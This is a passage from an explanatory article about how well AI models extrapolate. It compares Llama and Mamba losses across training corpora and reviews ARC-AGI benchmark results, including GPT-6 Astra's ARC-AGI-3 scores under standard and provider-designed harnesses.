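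The published losses in the table illustrate this for individual networks. Each network has about 420 million parameters and had processed about eight billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba has no attention and instead updates a running summary as it processes text. FineWeb-Edu contains web pages selected for educational value, C4 contains general web pages, and the Pile contains many kinds of text. HellaSwag consists of everyday scenes to continue, and MMLU consists of exam questions.

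| Training text | Network | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on MMLU | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| The Pile (part) | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| The Pile (part) | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |

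The networks trained on C4 and on the Pile had almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, but with both architectures, those trained on C4 were better at everyday scenes and those trained on the Pile were better at exam questions. Most of this difference disappears in the average over the five tests. Architecture had a much smaller effect than the training text. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's average test loss was 0.16 lower than Llama's.

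Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that architectures can be chosen for efficiency, because networks that reach the same loss on the same data will do about equally well on the tests. Architecture is still important, since a design that learns faster reaches a lower loss with the same amount of computation, and therefore a lower test loss.

The result also does not show that the better training text taught the networks to extrapolate. Educational web pages probably contain much that resembles exam questions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not measure how similar the training text was to the tests. The networks they trained were small by current standards, although they also included some larger published ones. All the networks learned to predict the next token, and none of the tests involved anything like a shuffled alphabet.

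### ARC-AGI and the problem of staying new

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles meant to require rules that the solver has not met before. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and has to apply the same change to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, such as letting every object fall to the bottom or removing everything except the largest shape.

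Two systems scored much lower on the successor to *ARC-AGI-1* than on the original. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the second version, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second in May 2025. A specialised program from a 2024 contest scored 56.0% on the first and 2.5% on the second. The designers regard anything below 5% as noise. The lower scores could mean that the systems had adapted to the first version, that the second was harder, or both.

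The human baselines differ in kind, so they do not settle this. For the first version, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a study by LeGris and colleagues (2024) that collected people's answers to all 400 public evaluation puzzles. For the second, the designers kept a puzzle in the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. This guarantees that people can solve every puzzle, but an average person could still fail many of them.

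Suitable design and data can partly replace scale. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. Its developers built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the model and let it predict several tokens at once. With two attempts per puzzle, it solved about 76% of ARC-AGI 1's public evaluation set. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor.

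On the second version, the model solved about 17%. That is far above the scores of May 2025, but it suggests that much of the model's skill is specific to the first kind of puzzle. The company itself reported these results, and it changed the design, the data and the way of choosing answers together, so the report can't show which change helped most.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The third version replaced the grid pairs with small games. Players get no instructions and have to find out by playing what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the change partly by what happened to the earlier versions. Even carefully made puzzles can stop measuring how well a system handles new problems once developers collect training data aimed at them.

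People can solve all of the games. The designers set a baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, in 90-minute sessions of roughly nine games each. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Because this leaves out people who got stuck, it is stricter than a typical player's performance would be. A model's score depends on both what it solves and how few actions it needs relative to the baseline, so a score of 60% does not mean that it solved 60% of the games.

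When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% under conditions OpenAI designed.

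The two conditions differ in the harness, the program that passes the state of the game to the model and sends back its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses the record when it becomes too long. ARC Prize tested both at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The scores are in percent.

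| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Every score in this table comes from one model, with the same training data and architecture, yet the scores range from 17.5% to 99.9%. Under the Standard harness, going from low to maximum reasoning raised the score by 45 points, although the model did better with no explicit reasoning than with a little. Under the other harness, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score.

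An earlier OpenAI model showed the same dependence. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing long records tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With both changes, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Which harness allows the fairer comparison with people is debatable. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the 99.9% score relied on software that rival developers cannot use. That is a good reason to compare models by their standard scores, as ARC Prize does. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that loses its reasoning between moves is at a disadvantage. Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the Provider Adapter harness supplied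 information about the games.

With that harness and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a separate trial with a third harness, it wrote programs for particular games, including one that solved mazes and another that predicted patrol movements. ARC Prize attributes those results jointly to the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help. The same caveat applies to GPT-4's use of code on the shuffled alphabet.

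The rise since March is much too large for the harness alone to explain, because Astra scored 62.7% without OpenAI's own memory features. The model itself must have improved. OpenAI has not disclosed what Astra learned from, so outsiders cannot tell how new the games were to it. The games in the official test are not public, so Astra is unlikely to have simply memorised them. But a set of demonstration games is public, and by July an agent called Tycho had reached 100% on it, according to an unverified score on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Developers could also build thousands of similar games for training.

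If OpenAI did so, Astra's success would resemble that of Lake and Baroni's network, which could handle a new grammar because it had practised on 100,000 others. Each game would still be new to Astra, but it would have practised learning unfamiliar games. If OpenAI did not, the score would be evidence of much broader extrapolation. The published results are consistent with both possibilities, and also with a change of architecture, a larger model or better training in reasoning. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train the same network with and without such games and test both versions with the same harness and the same limit on reasoning.

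ARC Prize does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action in a given state always has the same result. People cope with unfamiliar situations in which none of this holds, and ARC-AGI-3 does not test how well models handle such situations.
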